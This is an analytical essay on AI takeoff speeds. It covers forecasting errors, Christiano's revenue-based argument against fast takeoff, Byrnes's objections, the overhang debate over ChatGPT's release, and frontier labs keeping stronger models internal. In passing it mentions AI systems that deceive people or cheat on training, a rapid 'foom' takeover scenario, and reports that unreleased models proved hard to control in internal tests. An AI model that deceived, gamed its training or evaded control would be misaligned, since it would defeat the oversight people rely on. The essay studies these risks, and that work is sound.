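The forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2050. More than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median estimate was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The two surveys may have combined their answers differently, so the apparent four-year delay means little. But even after another year of rapid progress, the forecast was still about 28 years too late.

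Barnett misjudged a model that already existed, whereas the researchers misjudged future ones. The two errors are related, because anyone who underrates today's model starts the forecast from too low a point. But a forecaster can know today's models perfectly and still be wrong about how fast they will improve.

Todd, a writer on AI who had himself predicted fast progress, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some came from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025. The table includes FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.

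| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

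Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts for the two tests were even further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that the things they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

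Knowing about AI therefore did help, and the leaders' forecasts show that large underestimates were avoidable. But outsiders had good reason to discount what these leaders said, because they had products to sell and money to raise. Although the forecasters underrated the technology, they were about right on its wider effects so far. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. OpenAI's staff in 2022, by contrast, had understood the technology but underrated the response to it.

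Todd traced his own errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He had also not fully appreciated how steady growth looks on a test score, where regular doubling can badly surprise someone who expects equal gains. Suppose a score doubles every six months and has just gone from 2 to 4 percent. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 12 percent in two years, but if the doubling continues, the score will be 64 percent.

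AI's success in mathematics also changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Most of this change happened within three months. He now thinks AI research resembles the well-defined mathematical problems on which AI has done so well.

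The progress that changed Patel's mind had happened in public. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, barely coped with school competitions in 2024, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved less famous open problems early in 2026, before one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel had followed every step and still revised his forecast by years. He may also have revised it too far. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom he quotes, argues that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does.

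People closer to the work have reported similar mistakes. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel in *Noam Brown* (2026) that "we never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI". Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that even people who had expected fast progress, including himself, had expected too little.

Informed people still disagree despite the latest evidence. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Both thought that their difference was not huge and that urgent planning was needed at either probability. But Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

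### Why a continuous curve may give little warning

A weaker precursor serves as a warning only if somebody recognises what it can do early enough to act. Barnett had used models closely related to ChatGPT and misjudged them. If careful people can misjudge a model they have used, the discontinuous camp can accept a perfectly smooth capability curve and still expect the world to be caught off guard.

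A small calculation shows how much warning is left after a delay in recognition. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, that the warning system is *k* times weaker than the dangerous one, and that people take *L* months to recognise what the warning system can do. The weaker system arrives *d* × log₂ *k* months before the dangerous one, so the warning time is

*W* = *d* × log₂ *k* − *L*

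The table assumes a warning system eight times weaker than the dangerous one and a delay of eight months, about as long as developers had access to a GPT-3.5 model before ChatGPT came out.

| Capability doubles every | Weaker system arrives ahead by | Warning left after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 months | 28 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 4 months |
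| 2 months | 6 months | None, as recognition comes 2 months too late |

Capability grows smoothly in every row. When progress is fast, a delay that would hardly matter at a slower pace takes up all the warning time. The recent pace of METR's time horizons is close to the four-month row, though the length of a software task does not measure danger.

The continuous camp can answer that such errors are limited and soon corrected. ChatGPT fell within the range Barnett had thought possible, and he changed his mind once he used it. The public caught up within weeks. Todd corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Companies also have a strong financial reason to find out what their models can do, and far more people now watch for the next advance than in 2022. All of this should shorten the delay in recognition. If recognition took one month instead of eight,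 even capability that doubled every two months would leave five months of warning.

The disagreement then depends on whether recognition of progress speeds up as much as progress itself. Individuals who follow AI closely have corrected themselves within months, but AI researchers as a whole were still wrong by decades about mathematics less than two years before the Navier–Stokes result. The errors have also mostly been in the same direction, which would be odd if people fully learned from each one. But a real acceleration would produce the same pattern even among forecasters who had understood existing models well.

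Recognizing a model's abilities may not be enough to predict its effects either, since OpenAI's staff misjudged the public's response to a model they knew well. The formula doesn't account for this, so its warning times are upper limits on how long people have to prepare for a system's effects.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, the best-known gradualist, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He described a gradual process in which AI takes over more and more of AI research, and he worried that risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough to notice" when things start to go wrong. Mowshowitz remarked that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016. Christiano still differs from Yudkowsky on whether weaker systems will give warning signs, which matters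 for planning because better measurement can help only if there are signs to notice.

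## Whether the revenue that followed counts as evidence

ChatGPT turned language models into a large business. In an online discussion in spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, Christiano argued that the size of this business was evidence about takeoff. His argument depends only on how much money AI earns before takeoff begins, not on whether ChatGPT was a leap in ability or who had misjudged it.

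### Christiano's argument

Christiano wrote that most people in the safety field expect AI to make economic growth explosive eventually, so they mainly disagree about how much AI will do before then. On the continuous view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI can double world output annually, and automating the whole economy will look like an extension of that earlier trend.

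Supporters of the discontinuous view expect AI to earn less before takeoff than the continuous view forecasts, but they do not state how much less. Christiano suggested the figure could be anything from $10 million a year, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, a little short of the continuous forecast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how earnings could stay low until shortly before takeoff, using a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200.

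Christiano's range covers six tenfold increases in revenue, and he spread the discontinuous view's probability evenly over them (a log-uniform distribution). Takeoff is then as likely to begin while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million as while it is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Each tenfold rise without a takeoff rules out a sixth of the original probability. Such a rise doesn't count against the continuous view, which implied all along that revenue would pass these levels.

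At $1 billion, revenue has risen through two of the six steps. The probability of this was one under the continuous view and two thirds under the discontinuous view, because the latter implied a one-third chance that takeoff would already have begun. The observation is therefore 1.5 times as probable under the continuous view, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 in its favour. For annual revenue of *R* dollars within the range, the ratio is 6/(13 − log₁₀ *R*).

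| Annual revenue reached | Share of the discontinuous view's probability used up | Likelihood ratio for the continuous view | Belief in the continuous view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

The ratios are cumulative, so a reader who had already accounted for the first $1 billion should only double the odds when revenue reaches $100 billion. The starting point also matters a lot, since someone who began 90 percent sure of a discontinuous takeoff would still be 75 percent sure at $100 billion.

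Christiano complained that defenders of fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, were "not owning the predictions of their view". He wrote that growing revenue was consistent with their view, but that the continuous view practically implied it. He admitted that the test is lopsided, because no amount of revenue could favour fast takeoff, but he thought this was unavoidable. Similarly, if one person expects the world to end on the last day of the year and another thinks every day is equally likely, each uneventful day counts slightly against the second.

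The upper end of the range is somewhat arbitrary. At $10 trillion the ratio becomes infinite, which isn't sensible. Christiano offered to raise the limit to $100 trillion, which lowers the ratio at $100 billion from 3 to about 2.3.

### What the AI companies have earned

Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. He thought existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress.

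Revenue grew faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, gives most of the figures below for OpenAI and Anthropic. The combined totals for 2023 and 2024 are worked back from their growth rates, and OpenAI's 2025 figure is that year's combined total minus Anthropic's share.

| Date | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised | Together |
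|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | – | – | About $2 billion |
| End of 2024 | – | $1 billion | About $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | $105 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) | $131 billion |

By Todd's count, the two companies' combined revenue passed $100 billion in July 2026. Superforecasters had expected it to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. By Christiano's arithmetic, a reader who started at even odds should now be about 76 percent confident in the continuous view.

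These are annualised figures, which project a short period's sales over a whole year, so for a fast-growing company they far exceed what it has earned. If the combined rate grew by a constant percentage from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late August, the two companies took in only about $40 billion in those eight months. If the rate then stays near its autumn level through December, their revenue for 2026 will be roughly $80 billion. OpenAI's figure also includes some guesswork. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

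The companies also count sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but that figure had been adjusted to match Anthropic's method, and OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. Adding the $50 billion to Anthropic's $81 billion mixes the two methods. Under Anthropic's method, the two companies' combined revenue is about $150 billion.

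A third complication is which companies to include. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Adding up every company's sales would overstate the total because the companies buy from one another. In an example from Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a customer pays $100 for an app. The app's maker pays an AI company for its model, and the AI company pays for hosting. The three firms' combined revenue is $190. Exponential View instead credits $40 to the app, $30 to the AI company and $30 to the host, which adds up to the $100 the customer spent.

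None of this changes Christiano's argument much, because it depends on the logarithm of revenue. The likelihood ratio is about 2.9 at $80 billion, 3.2 at $131 billion and 3.5 at $200 billion. He had warned that revenue was sensitive to unimportant accounting questions and that spending on AI might be a more robust measure.

Revenue has grown unevenly, which is a separate matter from its level. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualised revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion, in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that a similar spurt began in late 2025, when coding agents, which write software with little supervision, crossed a critical threshold of ability. Someone in the discontinuous camp can therefore accept Christiano's 3 to 1 and still cite the rise after ChatGPT as a small threshold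 effect.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, links the stall to the company's newest model. Anthropic kept growing, although Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that the company warned in its stock-market filing that growth may slow sharply.

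Two flat months at one company are too few to establish a plateau. A plateau lasting many years would count against the continuous camp, which needs revenue to reach the trillions. But it would also be consistent with AI never causing explosive growth, a possibility Christiano's comparison leaves out.

The choice of technology affects the revenue figure much more than the choice of companies. Christiano counted "general and giant deep learning systems", meaning those whose economic value more than doubles when their computing power doubles. Counting every system that uses machine learning, including those that choose advertisements for Google and Meta, might have put revenue above $100 billion before ChatGPT existed, while counting only systems that can do everything a person can would still give zero.

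### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI that learns like a brain might behave, objected to Christiano's choice of technology. Byrnes thought takeoff would probably be fast, with less than two years between people widely understanding how AGI algorithms can work and AI transforming everything. But he did not consider language models an early form of AGI, and he thought no early form existed yet.

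Christiano was therefore asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. Belief in fast takeoff doesn't imply an answer, and Byrnes objected that Christiano had treated the lack of an answer as a log-uniform forecast, meaning one spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes compared this to judging the law of conservation of energy by the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law implies nothing about the half-life, so it would be absurd to treat it as making a log-uniform prediction from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to think less of the law when the half-life turns out to be about twelve years.

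Byrnes would forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do now, what they may do in future and how large the relevant markets are. If his forecast failed, he would revise those beliefs rather than his belief in fast takeoff. Similarly, a physicist can use conservation of energy to predict the total energy of the products of radioactive decay, but needs other knowledge to predict the half-life.

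Christiano answered that a belief about takeoff cannot be so independent of what happens before it. If language models transform the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff, and AGI in Byrnes's sense would matter much less to people working on AI risk. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting that language models will not transform the world first. Some amount of revenue, perhaps $10 trillion, has to count against that prediction. The analogy fails here because conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life.

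Byrnes expected that AI would not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did unless it differed in important ways from current language models. But he thought the evidence so far hardly bore on that expectation, and that most people would find it wild to claim otherwise.

Christiano disagreed. He argued that a rapid rise in revenue and investment is almost certain beforehand if large deep learning systems are going to transform the world, and that 25 percent is a generous estimate of its chance if they are not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1. He said his own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25 to 50 percent. Applying the full ratio would have raised it to 57 percent, so he updated slightly less than his own estimates allowed.

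### Where a plateau would fall

Both men then had to explain how far revenue from language models could rise before levelling off. Byrnes thought the models might eventually matter as much as the internet, the car or the printing press. He considered that a huge effect by ordinary standards, but not one that would change how people should think about AGI. Such a technology might not cause small early failures that resemble a later catastrophe, or change the world so much that current safety plans stop making sense.

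Byrnes also argued that the early revenue should not have surprised anyone. Translation was supposedly a $60 billion a year industry, and tourists had used free machine translation since the 1990s even though it was bad. He thought it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. He admitted he was guessing at what had been obvious to people in the past.

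This objection can remove Christiano's evidence entirely. Suppose that everyone had always expected language models to earn at least $100 billion a year, and that we spread the discontinuous view's probability evenly from there to $10 trillion. Reaching $100 billion is then no evidence, and reaching $1 trillion favours the continuous view by only 2 to 1. Today's revenue counts for a factor of three or for nothing depending on the lower end of the range, which Christiano chose after ChatGPT had come out.

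Byrnes has a good case at $1 billion of revenue, since translation alone might have brought in that much. His case is much weaker at $100 billion. Even when the models were already in wide use, superforecasters did not expect the two leading companies to reach that level in 2026. Christiano added that nobody could have been sure in advance that training a system to imitate human writing would make it good enough for customer support, marketing copy or help with software. He treated revenue as a rough measure of how much human work deep learning could automate, and thought each increase made a fundamental divide between language models and AGI less plausible.

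He pressed Byrnes to name a principle that would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. Byrnes replied that he thought AGI was about being able to figure out something one does not know, rather than knowing how to do many things. He argued that language models are very good at recombining concepts from their training data, but much worse at inventing useful concepts that no human has had, or at noticing and resolving contradictions in their beliefs and permanently learning the result.

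If a system could make discoveries reliably and indefinitely, each one would help it make the next. Byrnes compared this to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He expected language models to fall short of this kind of self-improvement and mainly assist skilled people rather than replace them. On this theory, their revenue would level off once they had taken over the work that requires existing knowledge.

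AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models will only assist experts. It is weaker evidence against the rest of Byrnes's theory, because a system can solve a very hard problem over a few days without being able to keep learning indefinitely. The details of his theory were also hard to establish. In Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he declined to argue publicly for a plateau because an accurate account of what language models lack could help somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

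In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep improving, and each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but none of them will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter. This makes the theory compatible with much more revenue growth than the original version seemed to allow. Christiano's question still applies, however, because systems that earned $10 trillion a year would be transforming the economy whatever they couldn't do.

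Another participant defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing a weak kind of mental work, which cannot develop into general intelligence, from a strong kind, which can. Someone who accepts this distinction should look for signs of the strong kind in what language models produce, and can ignore what customers pay for that output. Christiano replied that he had seen only vague accounts of the distinction and wanted a description of tasks that language models could not do. Until he got one, he would judge the view by what it seemed to him to predict.

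The same participant accepted that the continuous view deserved some credit but thought a factor of four was too small to complain about, since Yudkowsky could accept it and still regard fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. Christiano answered that in messy subjects people rarely get evidence stronger than a factor of two at a time. He argued that nobody should ignore a couple of such factors every few years, because ten are enough to lower someone's confidence from 99.9 percent to 50 percent.

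A plateau could also come from the time people spend checking an AI's work. A commentator quoted in a later discussion argued that where reliability matters, a long period of partial automation should come before the need for human labour suddenly disappears. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and checking an AI's attempt takes two. As the AI improves, the human time per task falls towards two hours, so one person can do up to five times as much work. When the AI becomes reliable enough to go unchecked, those two hours disappear and human time no longer limits output. Steady improvement in one kind of AI could therefore produce a plateau in its usefulness followed by a jump, without the missing ingredient that Byrnes has in mind.

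Revenue can also stay low because it has too little time to grow. Christiano thought this was the most realistic way to believe in fast takeoff without making a prediction about existing systems. If AGI is only a few years away, weaker AI cannot spread through the economy before it arrives. He now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. Even if the whole generative AI market tripled in that year, it would reach only about $600 billion, far below the tens of trillions that he associated in 2023 with slow takeoff. By his revenue test, superintelligence arriving that soon would probably count as a fast takeoff, however gradually AI took over the research that led to it.

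### The case that language models reveal little about takeoff

Byrnes made his fullest case in June 2025, in an essay about a scenario he called "foom and doom". In its most extreme form, a small team with modest computers builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks. Byrnes wrote that most safety researchers considered the scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted, but that he still largely believed it. He did not expect language models to reach superintelligence, though he estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance saw them as being on a smooth path to it.

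If Byrnes is right, ChatGPT and the revenue that followed belong mostly to the history of a different technology. In his scenario, a team that discovered better algorithms would not have to spend years earning the money for a giant data centre, because it would not need much computing power. He estimated in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that a human brain performs fewer calculations per second than one good graphics processor. With better algorithms, he thought, transformative AI might need no more computing power than GPT-4, and perhaps far less.

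Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that people had gathered some evidence against the scenario, though it had not been refuted. The scenario implied almost nothing about investment in earlier AI systems, he wrote, and Yudkowsky, at least, had predicted that those systems would have little economic effect. The more gradual view predicted massive investment, which then happened. Greenblatt put the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1, which would raise 50 percent confidence in the gradual view to 67 percent but lower 90 percent confidence in Byrnes's scenario only to 82 percent.

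Investment has since grown much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This strengthens Greenblatt's evidence only a little, since most of the surprise was that investors would spend so heavily on AI at all. The spending also reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong about how capable language models can become.

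Greenblatt put the chance of the most extreme version of the scenario at about 3 percent. In that version, the team has the equivalent of fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the rise takes less than two weeks. His estimate assumed that no better-funded group got there first and that nobody was deliberately holding AI back. He thought it unlikely because he expected computing power to remain a major driver of progress, and poor versions of a technology to come before good ones even if a new kind of AI replaced language models. These reasons had little to do with revenue. But he gave a 10 percent chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, a sudden advance would be worth at least two years of overall progress.

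Greenblatt's ratio is smaller than Christiano's, but he too gives less credit to a view that left the outcome open than to one that predicted it. That is fair if both views answer the same question about what happens before takeoff, and Byrnes had conceded that his view implied a limit to what language models would do. In 2023 Byrnes could have replaced Christiano's range with his own. He spent some time that spring working out where he expected language models to level off, but kept most of the details private.

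## Whether releasing early makes later change less abrupt

If ChatGPT closed a perception gap, as Christiano believed, its release may have made later change less abrupt because the public had less left to discover. Critics thought the release mainly gave everyone less time to prepare.

### Christiano's overhang argument

Christiano made the argument in January 2023 to defend his work on RLHF against critics who thought that more useful models would bring dangerous systems sooner. He agreed that holding back would slow progress at first, because companies invest less in models that look worse than they are. But he argued that computing power keeps improving in the meantime, and that a method like RLHF is fairly obvious, so somebody will eventually adopt it. People then realise they underestimated AI, investment rises quickly from a low level, and much of the delayed progress happens more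 abruptly, over a shorter period.

For the same reason, he would rather see the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since spending that is already high has less room to jump. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems that actually deceive people or cheat on their training. On this view, gaining time early is not worth losing it later.

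He put rough numbers on this in a discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a critical essay by the AI safety company Conjecture. If making AI look better a year sooner brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, safety researchers lose one early year and gain half a late one. A late year must then be worth twice as much to them for the gain to equal the loss. If they gained only a quarter of a year, it would have to be worth four times as much. He gave the example of a world that built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early. He guessed that this world would have reached the AI abilities of 2023 in about 2018, only five years early, and would probably have been safer.

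Christiano thought that speeding up AI had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, and that the time regained later only made it less harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that slowing AI down does harm from the claim that it helps less than it seems to, and Christiano was making the second claim.

He also said it was reasonable to consider OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT "really destructive", and he preferred Anthropic's quieter handling of its own chatbot. He thought critics should object when a company deliberately creates hype, but not when safety research happens to make products better. However, his argument seems to apply to both cases, because people underestimate a model if they cannot easily try it, just as they do if nobody has trained it to be useful.

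### Altman's case for successive releases

Altman defended public release in his January 2023 interview. He said the most responsible approach was to introduce AI very gradually, so that people, institutions and policymakers could learn what it can and can't do before they had to deal with something extremely powerful. ChatGPT had already started an argument about cheating in schools, and he preferred to have such arguments while the stakes were low. He had learned from the Covid pandemic that society can adapt to massive changes faster than he had thought.

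OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published the next month, made this company policy. OpenAI would deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". This would give governments time to regulate and the economy time to adjust. OpenAI still expected the last stages of the transition to happen quickly, even if the first were slow.

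This case depends on people having time to adapt between releases, but not on Christiano's claim that faster progress now means slower progress later. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that OpenAI was not giving people that time. He wrote that a company serious about gradual change would release one system, then wait to release the next until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from the first. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. He granted only that OpenAI was not doing years of research in secret and releasing it all at once.

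OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favour frequent releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says that the company's preference for learning from systems in use fits well with its business strategy. The argument could still be right, but OpenAI would probably have wanted to release its products anyway.

The history of GPT-3 is a more awkward problem for Altman. He said the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT should have been predictable, since developers had been able to use GPT-3 for two and a half years. But it surprised most people, because a series of releases prepares only those who try them, and most people had never used GPT-3.

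### The case that the launch bought little time

Safety researchers already had access to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 before ChatGPT came out. In the discussion of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), one participant said these researchers had been doing good work on those models and did not seem to be working very differently after the launch. For them, the launch brought more hype and investment, and so less time.

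Another argument in that discussion was that even without the launch, some later product would probably have alarmed the public, perhaps at no later a stage in the technology's development. The race between companies was more clearly an effect of OpenAI's releases. Alexander doubted that OpenAI had gained a useful lead in return, since rivals had caught up with its earlier models within months.

Others thought the alarm was useful. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the safety researcher Andrew Critch considered OpenAI a good influence on balance because its products were useful enough to attract attention and flawed enough to make the risks concrete. He also supported a pause in developing superintelligence, so his approval of the release was not a call for faster progress. One reader added that if the releases had been further apart, people might have got used to each one without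 ever becoming alarmed. That is a problem for Altman's case, because the gradual change he wanted might have prompted less preparation than the rush that occurred.

Conjecture objected to the overhang argument itself, arguing that nobody can close an overhang without also discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason in steps. According to Conjecture, a small group of people who played the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for some years, and AI companies began training models to use it once it became public. Christiano replied that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive.

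Conjecture also argued that a small advance now compounds into a large one later. A researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind answered that exponential growth does not have this effect. If capability doubles every *d* months, a one-off gain of a fraction *g* brings every later level forward by

*d* × log₂(1 + *g*)

With a doubling time of 12 months, a one-time 10 percent gain saves about 1.7 months, whether it comes early or late. A release can save more time if it makes growth permanently faster, for example by drawing in new competitors. If AI would otherwise have needed ten years to reach some level, growth that is 5 percent faster throughout saves almost six months. How far ChatGPT's launch brought AI progress forward therefore depends mainly on how much lasting competition it created.

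### How many weeks ChatGPT cost

In January 2023, Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's launch. Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment, or 2 to 5 percent of the $200 billion to $500 billion he estimated would be invested in AI in 2023. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that the launch had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, though he said he had not thought about it much.

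Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful as an ordinary dollar of AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and expected the new investment to attract more. The multiplier accounts for most of the disagreement, since applying it to Christiano's one to four weeks gives three to twenty. Both men were guessing, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about how to weigh different kinds of investment.

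In the May discussion, one participant gave a much larger figure, guessing that without OpenAI the world would have developed something like ChatGPT three to seven years later. This estimate includes the effects of OpenAI's earlier decisions to build GPT-3 and invest in RLHF, so it measures the influence of the whole company rather than of the launch alone. The models already existed by November 2022, so the launch could affect only what happened afterward.

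The estimates in weeks can be set against the notice that the public gained. Christiano thought GPT-4 would probably have closed the perception gap if ChatGPT had not, which would have been 15 weeks later. A participant in the May discussion guessed that Google and others were about six months from launching products of their own. Subtracting the time lost from the earlier notice gives the change in how long the public had between noticing language models and facing advanced AI:

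| Advanced AI arrives earlier by | Change in notice if GPT-4 had closed the gap | Change in notice if a rival had closed it after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 14 weeks more | 25 weeks more |
| 4 weeks | 11 weeks more | 22 weeks more |
| 8 weeks | 7 weeks more | 18 weeks more |
| 16 weeks | 1 week less | 10 weeks more |

The public gained more notice than it lost in time in every case but one, even on most of Habryka's range. Safety researchers who were already using the models gained no notice and lost between one and sixteen weeks. The launch may therefore have been both good for public awareness and bad for technical research.

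However, a few weeks' extra notice helps less if the world is harder to manage. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies as about the date, and thought regulation would be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Someone replied that large companies often welcome regulation that they can afford but smaller rivals cannot.

### What could settle the question

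Christiano's argument implies that slower progress later partly offsets progress made early. In the discussion of Conjecture's essay, a researcher at AI Impacts reported a preliminary check of data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. If that is right, slower progress later does not offset an early gain. The researcher stressed that the data were limited and probably incomplete, that nobody had done rigorous statistics on them, and that Christiano's view still seemed more likely.

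A simpler test is whether later releases surprised people less. Forecasters kept underestimating AI in 2025 and 2026, which seems to count against the idea that releases keep expectations accurate. But progress also sped up, and nobody knows how surprised people would have been if companies had kept their chatbots private.

Asking people about existing models would be more informative than asking about future ones. Researchers could ask people what the best current model can do, compare their answers with tests of the model, and repeat this after each release. If public access works as Altman hoped, people's errors should shrink over time and be smaller among those who use the models. Barnett's experience fits this, since he corrected his view of the technology within days of trying ChatGPT. If errors stayed just as large among regular users, that would suggest that releases do little to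 prepare anyone. The comparison would be stronger if it included models that the public could not use, of which there were several by 2026.

### Models that stay inside the companies

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, then its best. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and data generation. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that this one was a smaller step forward than Mythos. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could be used for hacking. In September it decided to release Astra widely but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*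 (2026).

The gap seems to have grown since. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

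Keeping the best models internal could reopen the perception gap, because most people judge AI by the models they can use. Suppose capability doubles every 131 days, the recent pace of METR's time horizons. Internal models six months ahead of a company's public ones would then be about 2.6 times as capable, and models a year ahead about seven times as capable. The public would still see steady progress, with a delay, if the lead stayed constant, but if the company stopped releasing new models, the gap would keep widening until a release, a theft or an accident revealed it.

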